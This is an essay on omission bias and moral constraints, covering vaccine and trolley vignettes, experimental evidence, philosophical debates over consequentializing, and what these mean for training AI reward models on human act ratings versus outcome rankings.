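# When People Approve an Act but Prefer a Different Outcome: The Evidence, and What It Means for Training AI

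## Judging an act and ranking its outcome

Philosophers and psychologists ask whether an act is acceptable and, separately, which of the possible results is better. The answers usually agree. People condemn arson, for example, and also think it better that the house is still standing. But a person may refuse to do something, sincerely think the refusal right, and still agree that things would have turned out better if they had done it. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether that combination makes sense, and psychologists have studied it since around 1990, mostly with short invented stories. The question now also matters in practice, because companies that build AI systems train them on human judgments and have to decide which judgments to collect.

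An *act judgment*, or act rating, is a person's verdict on whether something an agent does, or declines to do, is right, wrong or acceptable. An *outcome preference* is a person's ranking of the resulting situations, without regard to how they came about. A *reversal* occurs when people approve an act that leads to the outcome they rank lower.

### The vaccine example and its reversed default

Suppose a disease kills 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease completely, but it kills 7 of every 10,000 children who receive it. The children it kills are not necessarily the ones who would have died from the disease, and no test can identify them beforehand. Many people would say that 7 deaths are better than 10 and would still refuse to vaccinate.

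The example adapts one from *Reluctance to vaccinate*, in which the psychologists Ritov and Baron (1990) asked students for the highest vaccine death rate they would accept against a disease that kills 10 in 10,000. The average answer was about 5.5, which a vaccine that kills 7 would exceed. It is less clear how many people would refuse at exactly 7. Ritov and Baron wrote that most of their subjects showed no bias, but in *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, Baron (1994) recalled that most had answered well below 9. Baron also says he assumed, without asking, that anyone would judge a lower risk of death to be the better state of affairs. The assumption is reasonable, but showing a reversal requires asking the same person to judge both the act and the outcome.

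In one case, Baron collected judgments of both the act and its outcome. He and Jurney described several compulsory reforms to their subjects, including a 100% tax on gasoline to reduce global warming. In one study, 39% said they would vote for the tax. Of those who would vote against it, 48% thought it would do more good than harm. Most of that 48% gave unfairness or harm to some people as their reason.

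A refusal alone does not show a reversal, because a parent may expect a different outcome or rank the outcomes differently. Three parents might refuse the same vaccine for different reasons. The first distrusts the figures and thinks the vaccine kills 12 children. The second accepts the figures but thinks 7 deaths among children who would otherwise have lived are a worse result than 10 deaths from illness. The third accepts the figures, agrees that 7 deaths are the better result, and refuses anyway. Only the third shows a reversal. The first might accept the vaccine after seeing better data, and the second has an unusual ranking but acts in line with it.

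Experimenters try to prevent disagreements about the facts by stating the risks, but this works only if people believe the story. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, excluded ten people from one experiment for skipping a rating, giving no reasons or adding their own assumptions. The most common added assumption was that doctors should give the treatment for the sake of research. A similar problem could arise with the gasoline tax, since a voter might expect one coercive law to lead to worse ones, but Baron reports that no subject argued that way.

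The *default* is what happens if the agent does nothing. In the example so far, the child goes unvaccinated unless the parent acts. If the clinic instead vaccinates every child unless a parent cancels, the disease, the vaccine and the death rates stay the same, but doing nothing now leads to 7 deaths per 10,000 and acting leads to 10. A *paired-frame test* presents the same choice under both defaults, so it can tell apart rules that look alike under a single default.

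| Rule the parent follows | Vaccination only if the parent acts | Vaccination unless the parent cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the option with the fewest expected deaths | Vaccinates: 7 deaths | Leaves the appointment alone: 7 deaths |
| Avoid acting when an act could kill | Does nothing: 10 deaths | Does nothing: 7 deaths |
| Never let a child have a vaccine that can kill | Does nothing: 10 deaths | Cancels: 10 deaths |

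*Cost-benefit reasoning*, which means choosing by comparing the foreseen good and bad results of each option, produces the answers in the top row. A parent in the middle row changes sides when the default changes, and no ranking of the two death tolls can produce that change. If the parents in the lower two rows think 7 deaths are better than 10, both show a reversal under the ordinary default, but only the parent who objects to the vaccine itself still shows a reversal when the default changes.

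Baron and Goodwin (2020) observe in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* that in the standard moral dilemmas, the option with the better consequences requires action, while following the moral rule means doing nothing. A subject who dislikes acting therefore gives the same answer as one who respects the rule, and a researcher who sees only that answer cannot tell them apart.

Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, tested whether people favour inaction or simply the state they are already in, using choices in which change would happen unless the person objected. Fifty students chose between loan terms, library rules, insurance policies and similar pairs, in versions that varied separately which option was current and which required an act. When moving the act from one option to the other changed a student's choice, the shift favoured inaction 72% of the time. When changing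 only which option was current changed the choice, the shift favoured the current option 51% of the time, about what chance would give. This supports defining the default by inaction. Nobody in these stories risked death, though, so the result does not show what parents would do with the reversed vaccine choice.

### Four patterns

Reversals come in several kinds, and the vaccine example touches most of them.

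*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm caused by inaction less severely than equal or smaller harm caused by action. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, also review a broader usage that covers any preference for inaction when something bad might happen. Psychologists have applied the term both to people's own choices and to their judgments of other people's choices, which *The omission strategy* treats as separate phenomena. For example, a parent can decline to vaccinate their child and think no less of a neighbour who vaccinates theirs.

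Philosophers call the distinction between causing a harm and failing to prevent it *doing and allowing*. It is similar to the distinction between action and inaction, but the two don't match exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes an actor who ruins a performance by not turning up, which looks like doing harm through inaction. It also describes a benefactor who calls an attorney to cancel a payment, so that a child starves, which looks like allowing harm through an act. The parent who cancels a vaccination resembles that benefactor, because the cancellation is an act but the disease causes the death. Philosophers disagree about how to classify acts that remove a protection. So reversing the default cleanly swaps action and inaction, but it may not cleanly swap doing and allowing.

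*Harm as a means* is harm to a victim that the plan needs in order to work, unlike harm that is a side effect. Philippa Foot, the philosopher whose examples led to the trolley problem, described a judge who could stop a riot that would kill five people by framing and executing one innocent man. The judge's plan needs that man's death. She compared him with the driver of a runaway trolley who could steer away from five people and towards one, and who would be delighted if that one person jumped clear. Stories like these, in which harming one person would save several others, are called *sacrificial dilemmas*. Deaths from a vaccine are side effects, since the vaccine would work just as well if it killed nobody.

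*Protected values* are values that people say they must not trade for anything else, especially money. According to *Protected Values* (1997), they express absolute rules about actions rather than consequences. A parent who would refuse a vaccine whether it killed 1 child in 10,000 or 1 in a million holds such a rule.

### Why "bias" is a disputed word

Spranca and colleagues define a bias as a way of thinking that prevents people from achieving their goals, including their altruistic goals. By this definition, a person can be biased and still deny it after careful thought.

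Spranca and colleagues grant that the distinction between acts and omissions is usually a good guide, because people who do harm generally intend it more, know more about what they are doing and put more effort into it than people who let harm happen. But in the experiments the intentions, knowledge and results are the same for the act and the omission, and some subjects still condemn the act more. The researchers consider this an error, like that of a student who learns that base times height gives the area of a parallelogram and then applies the formula to a trapezoid.

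Baron adds an argument from the child's point of view. A girl faces a 10 in 10,000 risk of death from a disease and a 5 in 10,000 risk from the vaccine. Assuming she wants to live, she has reason to want other people to follow a rule that gets her vaccinated. If they don't vaccinate her because they would rather not cause a death, she is left with the higher risk.

Many philosophers think that what Baron considers a mistake reflects a *constraint*, a moral rule against doing a kind of act even when doing it would bring the better outcome. Warren Quinn, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, argued that people hold a stronger right against having harm done to them than against others allowing it, so an agent needs a weightier justification to do harm than to allow it. Quinn's view withstands a well-known counterexample by James Rachels, in which one man drowns his young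 cousin in the bath and another, who had planned to do the same, finds the boy already drowning and lets him die. Both men seem equally wicked. Quinn can agree, because neither has any justification, and the constraint concerns how much justification an act would need.

Frances Kamm offers a simpler test, in which a trolley is heading for five people and could be turned onto a track with five others. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, a bystander could either turn the trolley or leave it. Nearly everyone would say the bystander must leave it alone, though five people die either way.

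The two camps disagree about what such verdicts prove. Ritov and Baron argue that an appeal to intuition begs the question, because the soundness of the intuition is what is in dispute. Baron wants people to set aside the moral rules they already hold and ask which rules would best serve everyone's goals. A defender of constraints can reply that this starting point decides the matter in advance, because it excludes any reason not to kill that doesn't come from people's goals. Baron concedes that if people had a goal of avoiding harmful acts as such, apart from any moral teaching, his argument would support a rule that respects that goal, but he doubts that people have such a goal.

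Counting the people who refuse vaccines can't settle this. Someone can also accept constraints in general but think they don't apply to vaccination. The judge in Foot's story kills an innocent man who was safe, whereas vaccination lowers every child's risk. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, also doubt that the vaccine studies show omission bias, and question both the "omission" and the "bias".

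### Training a language model on human ratings

A language model, the kind of system behind a chat assistant, first learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. This makes it fluent but does not teach it which fluent replies people would want, so developers collect human judgments. Most commonly, a rater reads two replies to the same request and marks the better one.

Raters can judge only a tiny share of what a model might write, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their judgments. The reward model takes a request and a reply and scores the reply. A standard formula converts two scores into the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B, which is 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. An algorithm adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices raters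 made. Then the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and another algorithm adjusts the language model to write replies that score higher. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The mathematics works whichever question raters answer. Suppose an assistant manages a family's medical appointments and must decide whether to book the vaccination. Developers could show raters what the assistant did and ask whether it behaved acceptably. Or they could leave the assistant out and ask which is better, a group of children in which 7 of 10,000 die or one in which 10 do. An *act-trained model* is an AI rewarded according to human ratings of acts, and an *outcome-trained model* is one rewarded according to human rankings of outcomes. If raters prefer 7 deaths to 10 but dislike an assistant that books a vaccine that can kill, outcome training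 would encourage booking, while act training would discourage it.

Ordinary ratings are closer to act ratings, because a rater usually reads a reply and never learns what came of it. But they can also reflect the rater's beliefs about outcomes. A rater who believes the vaccine kills 12 will mark the booking down, and so will a rater who accepts the figure of 7 but objects to causing deaths. The reward model receives the same mark from both. Marks can be ambiguous about defaults too. If the child in every rated example stays unvaccinated until someone acts, the marks fit "do not act" and "do not vaccinate" equally well. At a clinic that vaccinates automatically, the first rule would have the assistant let the vaccination go ahead, and the second would have it opt the child out.

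Whether an AI *should* adopt a human constraint depends on what justifies the constraint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm points out that a constraint justified by the victim's moral status applies to machines as much as to people, but one justified by the agent's personal point of view may not apply to a machine without experiences.

How the question is presented can also matter. Bartels (2008) found that when people evaluated a decision to harm in isolation, their endorsement of moral rules affected their approval. When they evaluated both options together, the total harm affected their approval, but the distinction between doing and allowing harm did not. Raters of AI replies usually compare two at a time, but that alone may not shift their ratings towards outcome preferences. Spranca and colleagues also presented cases side by side, in a story where a tennis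 player either recommends a food that will make his rival ill or keeps quiet when the rival orders it himself. Of their 57 subjects, 37 still rated keeping quiet as less bad.

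## Can a ranking of outcomes reproduce judgments of acts?

The parent who avoids any act that could kill does nothing under both defaults. No ranking of the two death tolls can produce that pair of choices. To prove this, suppose she follows a ranking, so that she condemns an option exactly when another available option leads to a better result.

1. Under the ordinary default, doing nothing leads to 10 deaths per 10,000 and booking the vaccine leads to 7. She condemns booking, so her ranking puts 10 deaths above 7.
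2. Under the reversed default, doing nothing leads to 7 deaths and cancelling leads to 10. She condemns cancelling, so her ranking puts 7 deaths above 10.
3. A ranking can't put each toll above the other, so she isn't following one.

The proof works only if she condemns the act. If she stays at home but thinks either option is acceptable, she may be indifferent between the death tolls and not want to make a phone call. The proof also doesn't cover a parent who never lets a child have a vaccine that can kill, because both of that parent's choices are consistent with ranking 10 deaths as the best outcome. Only asking the parent separately about the death tolls would reveal a reversal, which also matters for paired-frame tests of AI systems.

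### Writing the act into the outcome

A defender of rankings can reply that the first parent ranks outcomes by how many children die and also by whether they die through something she did. Philosophers call this kind of reply *consequentializing*, after consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if its outcome is the best available. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's method, which is to take whatever features of an act a moral theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, for example, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. Brown lists Dreier, Jennie Louise and Douglas Portmore among those who think this works for every, or nearly every, moral theory.

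A ranking of outcomes can reproduce the judgment in the parent's case. Each death counts as 1, each death that follows from her own act counts an extra 0.5, and lower totals are better.

| Default | What she does | Deaths | Surcharge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ordinary | Books the vaccine | 7 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Reversed | Nothing | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Reversed | Cancels the vaccine | 10 | 5 | 15 |

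Doing nothing now ranks higher both times, and any surcharge above 3/7 of a death gives the same result. (Someone who thinks cancelling only allows the disease to kill can drop the last surcharge, since 10 is still worse than 7.) The contradiction disappears because the parent is ranking four things instead of two. But her ranking is no longer an outcome preference. If she agrees that, leaving aside her own part, 7 deaths are better than 10, she still shows a reversal.

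The table may not explain the parent's refusal, because the refusal is the only evidence for a surcharge of 0.5. Brown compares the recipe to a painter who is hired to paint a red house blue and instead builds a blue copy next door. He thinks consequentializers can answer this objection only by defining "the good" as whatever people ought to maximize, and then the ranking can't serve as an independent check on the verdicts. The ranking still gives predictions. A parent with a surcharge of 0.5 should accept a vaccine that kills 6, because 6 deaths and a surcharge of 3 come to 9. If a parent refuses at any death rate, the ranking needs a surcharge that no number of lives can outweigh.

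Some moral views don't fit any single ranking of worlds. Brown proves that a theory's verdicts fit one if and only if they meet three conditions: they don't depend on who is choosing, they always leave at least one permissible option, and if they ever permit x while forbidding y, they never permit y when x is available. A parent who thinks it is always wrong to cause a child's death and always wrong to let a preventable one happen holds a view that fails the second condition, because she could face a choice in which every option is wrong.

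Someone who accepts whatever is good enough breaks the last condition. Brown's example is a rule that permits any option with at least 80% of the best available well-being. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the cutoff is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If the third option is worth 60 instead of 120, the cutoff falls to 80 and the first two are both right. The example is artificial, but people often use "acceptable" to mean "good enough", and those who do may change their verdict on an act when a third option appears.

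### Killing one person to prevent five killings

The surcharge in the table applied to deaths through *the parent's* act, and a harder case shows why the recipe needs that detail. Five murderers are each about to kill someone. You can stop all five, but only by killing a sixth person yourself. Anyone who accepts a constraint against killing says you may not. If the ranking counted killings as equally bad whoever commits them, one killing would be better than five, and you ought to kill the sixth person. The philosopher Robert Nozick called that approach a "utilitarianism of rights" and objected that it misses the point of rights, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of good results.

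A ranking of outcomes shared by everybody can become circular if it has to match judgments about acts. Suppose it is wrong for John to kill one person to stop George from killing two, and wrong for George to kill one person to stop John from killing two. Then the shared ranking must treat John's one killing as worse than George's two, and George's one killing as worse than John's two. Presumably it is also worse for either man to kill two people than to kill one. So John's one killing is worse than George's two, which are worse than George's one, which is worse than John's two, which are worse than John's one.

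The usual response is to give each agent a separate ranking. John's ranking puts killings by John near the bottom, and George's does the same for killings by George. John and George can then agree on every fact and moral principle and still disagree about which of two worlds is better. Brown considers describing everyone as having the same aim, as two runners both aim to win the race. He rejects this because nothing anyone does could settle how John's violation in one world compares with George's in another. Many different rankings would fit the verdicts equally well, so there would be no single good for everyone to maximize. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues instead that constraints are consistent with a value common to all agents, if agents assess states of affairs from the first person.

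Sometimes even a separate ranking for each agent is not enough. Suppose you planted a bomb yesterday that will kill five people, you now regret it, and the only way to stop it is to push a stranger onto it. If your ranking counts killings by you, there are five if you hold back and one if you push, so pushing ranks higher. But a constraint against killing forbids pushing. To reproduce that verdict, the ranking has to single out killings you commit now, so it will change from one day to the next.

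A ranking that depends on whether someone was "killed by me" is awkward to collect from many people, as a developer of a reward model might want to do. Raters who compare outcomes from outside the story have killed nobody in it, so "killed by me" applies to none of their options.

### A result about evaluators who care about more than welfare

Putting killings into a shared ranking has another drawback. *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2001) shows that if an evaluator's ranking depends on anything besides how well off individuals are, it must sometimes favour an option that is worse for everyone. This violates the *Pareto principle*, the rule that if everyone prefers one option to another, the first option is better.

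1. The evaluator cares about something besides welfare. So there must be two situations, X and Y, in which each person is exactly as well off, and yet the evaluator scores X higher.
2. Start from Y and give every person a little more of some good that they all want. Call the result Y+. Everyone is better off in Y+ than in X.
3. Assume *continuity*, which here means that a tiny change in the amount of that good changes the score only by a tiny amount. If the gift is small enough, Y+ still scores below X.
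4. So the evaluator ranks X above Y+, although everyone prefers Y+.

Suppose two towns have 10,000 children each, and in both the vaccine kills 7, equally early and painfully. In the first town the clinic vaccinated automatically, and in the second each parent booked the vaccination. The towns are equally well off, including in how people feel about what happened, but the evaluator subtracts 5 points for every death that follows from a parent's act. The second town therefore scores 35 points lower. If each child in the second town also gets a sweet worth a thousandth of a point before anyone falls ill, that adds 10 points in all. The second town still scores 25 points lower, though every child in it is better off than the matching child in the first.

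An evaluator can avoid the theorem's conclusion by letting welfare decide first and using everything else only to break exact ties. A single sweet would then overturn the verdict, which continuity rules out. Howard Chang raised this kind of objection to an earlier draft in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), arguing that the result covers only theories that meet conditions of continuity and independence. Woo (2018) agrees that continuity is a problematic assumption and rebuilds the theorem on a weaker one, which prevents small errors from becoming large ones. Breaking only exact ties also does little for people who accept constraints, since a rule against killing that gives way to a sweet barely constrains anyone. A stricter evaluator, who says no number of sweets could make up for a killing, violates the Pareto principle directly, so the theorem isn't needed to show the conflict.

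In 2003 Chang, Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden added that the result holds within one society, with people's preferences fixed, but that it needs further assumptions to constrain how rankings may differ between societies. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) replied that this was true but irrelevant, because ideas such as "the punishment should fit the crime" depend on more than welfare even within a single society.

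A better reply for a defender of constraints is to decline to score states of the world, since the theorem applies to people who do. Someone can think that neither town is worse than the other and that each parent was still wrong to book, because the constraint prohibits the booking without ranking the towns. Schuessler (2020) makes a similar argument about deontologists, the philosophers who accept constraints, in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*. He argues that they differ from consequentialists in their view of what an agent is accountable for, and that they don't need a separate ranking for each agent.

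This reply defeats the theorem as stated, but a similar worry arises about choices. The girl in Baron's argument has reason to want other people to break a rule against causing deaths, and if every parent obeys the rule, every other child has the same reason. A defender can answer that the rule protects the children and that someone may waive that protection on their behalf. This seems right for vaccines. It doesn't help with the judge who frames an innocent man, but the objection is also weaker there, because the victim is plainly worse off and so the preference for breaking the rule isn't unanimous.

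### Why accept constraints at all?

Foot explained her trolley driver and judge cases by distinguishing duties not to injure people from weaker duties to help them. The driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge would have to injure one man to help five, and the duty not to injure takes priority. Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, who injures nobody if he does nothing. Foot's reasoning implies that he should do nothing, but Thomson thought he could turn the trolley. She suggested that a person may divert an existing danger from many people to fewer, but may not create a new danger to rescue people from a different one. A vaccine seems to fail that test because it is a new danger, but it lowers the risk for the same child it endangers, whereas a trolley threatens different people on each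 track.

Quinn (1989), *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, criticized the accounts of Foot and Jonathan Bennett and based the distinction on a person's authority over their own body. He thought that my body is really mine only if my say over what happens to it can hold even against the greater needs of others. If five people could use it whenever they needed to, it would belong to the group. He defended the rule against harm as a means on related grounds. A person who is used has an extra complaint, because the plan treats them as material available for the purpose.

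That rule gives odd results in Thomson's loop case, where the side track curves back towards the five, so turning the trolley saves them only because it hits the one person on the loop. His death is then a means of saving them, whereas on an ordinary side track it would be a side effect, though he would die in the same way. In the satirical post *What a way to go*, the victim complains that the rescuer was willing to kill him when his death was pointless but had second thoughts once it became useful. A defender of the rule can reply that the complaint is about the reasons for which he dies, but it is hard to believe that a few yards of track behind him matter so much.

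Bennett challenged the moral importance of the distinction between doing and allowing harm. On his analysis, a person does harm if most of the ways they could have moved would have avoided it, and allows harm if most would have led to it. A parent who doesn't take their child to be vaccinated therefore allows the disease to kill, because almost everything they could do other than go to the clinic leaves the child unvaccinated. Bennett accepted that this draws the line in about the right place, but he could find no reason why the number of other movements with the same result should matter morally. Defenders of the distinction usually conclude that his analysis is wrong. They then need a better one, and must also show that the difference it describes makes doing harm harder to justify than allowing it. A review of Woollard's book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), treats this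 second step as a separate task.

Defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing harm gain little by claiming that only doing harm *causes* it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Bennett, Shelly Kagan and Quinn all argue that allowing harm can cause it too. Some philosophers hold a stricter theory of causation, on which an omission causes nothing. But on that theory, a person who did not cause a death may still have been able to prevent it, so not having caused it no longer excuses them.

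Kagan also attacked the way both sides compare two cases that differ in one feature and conclude that the feature matters equally everywhere. Rachels's two cousins suggest that killing is no worse than letting die. Another pair of cases suggests the opposite, since I may let a child drown if I would die in the rescue, but I may not push a child into a pond to save my own life. If a single pair could settle the matter, these two pairs would prove a contradiction. The mistake is to assume that a moral feature adds a fixed amount of wrongness wherever it appears. Kamm agrees that a feature can matter differently in different contexts. This answers Rachels's argument against the distinction, but it also means that a defender can't establish the distinction with one well-chosen pair.

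### Should a bystander hope for the forbidden act?

In the case of the five murderers, suppose you are watching while somebody else decides whether to kill one person to stop them. If her killing is especially bad only in *her* ranking, your ranking just compares one killing with five, and you should hope she does it. Kieran Setiya argued in *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018) that this misdescribes ordinary morality. He thinks that if you shouldn't harm one person in a certain way to benefit others, then in general you shouldn't want other people to do it either, so you should hope she refuses.

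Dougherty (2011) had already argued in *Agent-neutral deontology* that constraints need not give each agent a special concern with their own acts, because everyone can share the aim that nobody kills to prevent more killings. This also breaks the circle between John and George, which assumed that killing two people is always worse than killing one. On Setiya's view, a single killing committed to prevent others is worse than two ordinary murders, so a person can obey the constraint and still follow a ranking that doesn't mention who they are. Setiya counts this as a form of consequentialism because he defines consequentialism by two claims, that you should do what has the consequences you should prefer and that what you should prefer doesn't depend on which person you are. Chappell (2017) quotes these claims in *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* and rejects them as a definition.

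The ranking is still strange, and Setiya offers an explanation. He says that when the only way to save five people is to kill a sixth, the five are already in a situation as bad as if they were certain to die: "Ethically speaking, the damage has been done." Killing the sixth then adds a death to that situation.

Chappell (2017), in *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology*, objects that the badness of killing to prevent killings has to grow without limit. Suppose five people are each about to kill someone to prevent five ordinary killings, and you could stop them all by killing one person. The constraint forbids that too, so your killing must be worse than all five of theirs, each of which is worse than five ordinary killings. Your killing is therefore worse than 25 ordinary killings, and another layer would make it 125. A reader suggested that the badness might stay with the original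 threats instead of accumulating in the last killing, and Chappell found that a plausible reading of Setiya. But he still thought it obvious that something good happens when five people live.

*The Cost of Constraints* (Chappell 2021) turns this into a stricter argument. Suppose the case where five murders go ahead scores 0 and one additional murder lowers the score by 1, so that six murders score −1. An agent kills one person to prevent the five murders but fails. Six people die, but her motive was better than a murderer's, so this case scores no lower than −1. If she succeeds, the case must still score below 0, because under the constraint she should have done nothing. Her success and her failure therefore differ by less than 1 point, which is less than the difference one ordinary murder makes, even though five lives depend on whether she succeeds.

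It is difficult to see how Setiya can widen that gap. An unsigned comment under Chappell's earlier post suggests that such conclusions sound odd only because people assume that an outcome's value is built up from the value of its parts. But Chappell's later argument needs only the claim that the success of the rescue matters more than one ordinary murder, which doesn't depend on adding up parts. *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* (Cox and Hammerton, 2021) also argues that Setiya's shared ranking fails to capture some features of constraints.

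The remaining option is to drop the link between what a person should do and what onlookers should want. The post *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* calls this "quiet" deontology and argues that it is embarrassing, because people who refuse to lie for the greater good would have to be pleased when others are willing to. Chappell asks what force a moral rule has if everyone else is right to want the agent to break it. A quiet deontologist can reply that the sixth person's claim not to be killed is a claim against whoever might kill them, and that onlookers who would rather see five people live do not wrong that person. The position is at least familiar. A parent might be relieved to hear that the clinic had vaccinated her child by mistake, and still believe it would have been wrong to book the appointment herself.

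## Harm by action and harm by inaction: vignette experiments

The arguments over constraints rely on judgments about cases, and philosophers mostly supply those judgments themselves. Psychologists instead write a short story, called a *vignette*, ask a few dozen or a few hundred people about it, and count the answers.

### The tennis player and the witness

The story of the tennis player who wants his rival to fall ill was one of a pair. In the other, Ellen sees a car accident and knows that Lyle caused it by driving through a stop sign, but she doesn't want him punished. In one ending she tells the police that the other driver, Peter, failed to stop. In another she tells them nothing. The police fine Peter in both. Spranca and colleagues gave the stories to 57 students, who rated the morality of each character from 0 (not immoral) down to −100. In Ellen's story, 39 students (68%) rated silence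 as less bad than lying, and none rated it as worse. Among the students who rated the two endings differently in either story, the average gap was 28 points, though for five of them it was only one point.

Readers may assume that someone who lies wants the result more than someone who stays silent. A second experiment ruled this out as far as a story can. In the endings where the characters stay silent, John, the tennis player, is about to recommend the harmful salad dressing when his rival Ivan orders it unprompted, and Ellen is about to lie when she hears one police officer blame Peter to another. Of 36 people, 33 said John's intention was the same whether he spoke or not, and 10 of those 33 still judged the recommendation more immoral. For Ellen, 5 of 33 judged the lie more immoral. None of them judged the silence worse. One person who judged John's recommendation more immoral also thought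 the silent John was "just damn lucky that Ivan orders before he can recommend."

The share of people who drew the distinction fell from about two thirds to 30% for John and 15% for Ellen. Inferred intention may explain part of that drop, but the second experiment also left out what happened next and asked the question differently, so it is hard to say how much.

The wording is also a weakness, because a question about John's morality invites subjects to judge his character. Someone who sets out to make a rival ill may well be a worse person, on average, than someone who takes advantage of luck. Spranca and colleagues concede in a footnote that a judgment of character might legitimately take account of this difference. One of their subjects separated John's character from what he did, calling him equally immoral in both cases but with "less blood on his hands" when he said nothing.

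### Replications and the pooled estimate

The students in the original experiment read all the endings side by side, so they could easily see what the researchers were comparing. Critics suspected that the effect depended on this. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, showed 313 Americans recruited online only one ending of each story and still found the effect. People who read that John recommended the dressing rated him 0.45 standard deviations more immoral than those who read that he kept quiet, and the gap for Ellen was 0.47. When asked to imagine being jurors, participants also awarded the victim more money if the harm came from an act.

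A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread around their average. If the ratings follow bell curves, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen reader of the harmful act gives a harsher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the harmful omission about 62% of the time. If there were no difference, the figure would be 50%.

Jamison and colleagues showed one ending at a time, and people rated the acts as more intentional than the omissions, by 0.28 standard deviations for John and 0.58 for Ellen. Spranca and colleagues had shown the endings side by side to prevent this difference in perceived intent. So although the replication is better evidence than the original study that the effect exists, it is worse evidence about the cause.

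Yeung, Yay and Feldman pooled 49 effects from 21 samples in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022). The average was again 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. On the bell-curve reading, that interval runs from 54% to 71%, so the average effect could be anywhere from barely noticeable to quite large. In an earlier review, Feldman and colleagues wrote that a 2020 version of this meta-analysis found "strong effects", which seems overstated.

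The effect was larger when researchers asked about morality and blame than when they asked people to make a decision. So people seem to condemn a harmful act more readily than they avoid one, which is a reason not to use ratings to infer what people would refuse to do. Yeung, Yay and Feldman also tested for publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. The results were mixed, with some indication of bias, but the effect persisted after most corrections. Thirteen articles were too few to determine which features of a story make the effect stronger.

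### When acting would do less harm

Neither the tennis story nor the witness story can show a reversal. Ivan gets the same stomach ache whether John speaks or not, and Peter pays the same fine, so a reader who prefers silence isn't approving a worse result. One reader might use the distinction between acting and not acting only to break ties, and favour acting as soon as it did slightly less harm. Another might let three people come to harm rather than harm two. Both could give the same answers about John. Equal-outcome stories do show that judgments of an act depend on more than the result, because the result doesn't vary. Testing whether other considerations ever outweigh the result requires a story in which acting leads to less harm than doing nothing.

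Spranca and colleagues used a vignette about a runaway train. Sam, a mechanic, can switch it between two tracks, one with three workers on it and the other with two. Thirty-two people ranked endings that varied in whether Sam switches the train and whether three or two workers end up at risk. In another comparison with equal outcomes, twenty-one thought it worse to send the train towards three workers than to leave it heading towards three. Only two ranked leaving three workers at risk above switching the train towards two.

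A medical case produced more reversals. An infection has a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A procedure prevents this, but itself has a 15% chance of causing brain damage. Forty-eight people rated treating and not treating from the points of view of a physician, the patient and a public health official. Then they rated the same options with the two percentages swapped. The average ratings from the physician's point of view, on a scale from −100 to 100, were typical.

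| Risks | Do nothing | Treat |
|---|---|---|
| 20% if the physician does nothing, 15% with treatment | −38 | +53 |
| 15% if the physician does nothing, 20% with treatment | +63 | −52 |

Most people favoured the lower risk in both rows. But they preferred doing nothing when it was riskier in 19 of 144 comparisons (13%), and preferred treatment when it was riskier in only 3 (2%). Ten of the 48 people chose the riskier option more often when it was doing nothing than when it was treatment, and one did the reverse. A person who favoured doing nothing wrote that with treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred."

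Swapping the percentages makes this a paired-frame test, which gives much better evidence. People who are careless or misread the numbers should pick the 20% risk about equally often whichever option carries it. The 2% is a rough estimate of how often that happens, which leaves about 11 percentage points for a preference against acting. Spranca and colleagues didn't separately ask which risk of brain damage was better, but it is hard to believe that anyone wanted the higher one. So a minority of their sample did show reversals.

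### How much vaccine risk people accept

The vaccine studies are meant to measure how much worse a result people will accept to avoid causing harm. In the first experiment by Ritov and Baron, 53 students chose the highest death rate the government should tolerate from a compulsory vaccine against a flu that kills 10 in 10,000. A vaccine that killed 9 or fewer in 10,000 would save lives overall. Of the students, 23% would tolerate no deaths, 57% chose a number from 1 to 8, and 9% chose 9 or 10. The remaining answers were unusable.

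Those figures combine several objections, since a student might dislike compulsion or think the programme costs too much. Ritov and Baron then changed one fact, so that the vaccine killed only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. The compulsion, the cost and the death toll stayed the same, but the share who accepted the highest risk rose from 9% to 47%. Many students had therefore objected to the deaths of children who would otherwise have lived. Their objection may reflect a rule against killing or an outcome preference about which children die, and the experiment can't separate the two.

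The average limit of about 5.5 comes from a second experiment, in which students decided for an imaginary child of their own. In another version, the vaccine killed nobody but sometimes failed, so some vaccinated children still died of flu. The average limit rose to 7.1. People who only wanted the fewest deaths would have answered at least 9 in both versions, so the average was 3.5 too low when the vaccine killed and 1.9 too low when it only failed. More than half of the shortfall therefore remained when vaccination couldn't cause a death. The scale probably explains some of the remaining shortfall, because the answers that save the most lives are at the top, so almost any confused answer looks like reluctance to vaccinate.

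Ritov and Baron got much larger numbers with a different question. They told 40 people how many children in 100,000 the vaccine would kill, and asked each of them how many flu deaths it would take before they would vaccinate.

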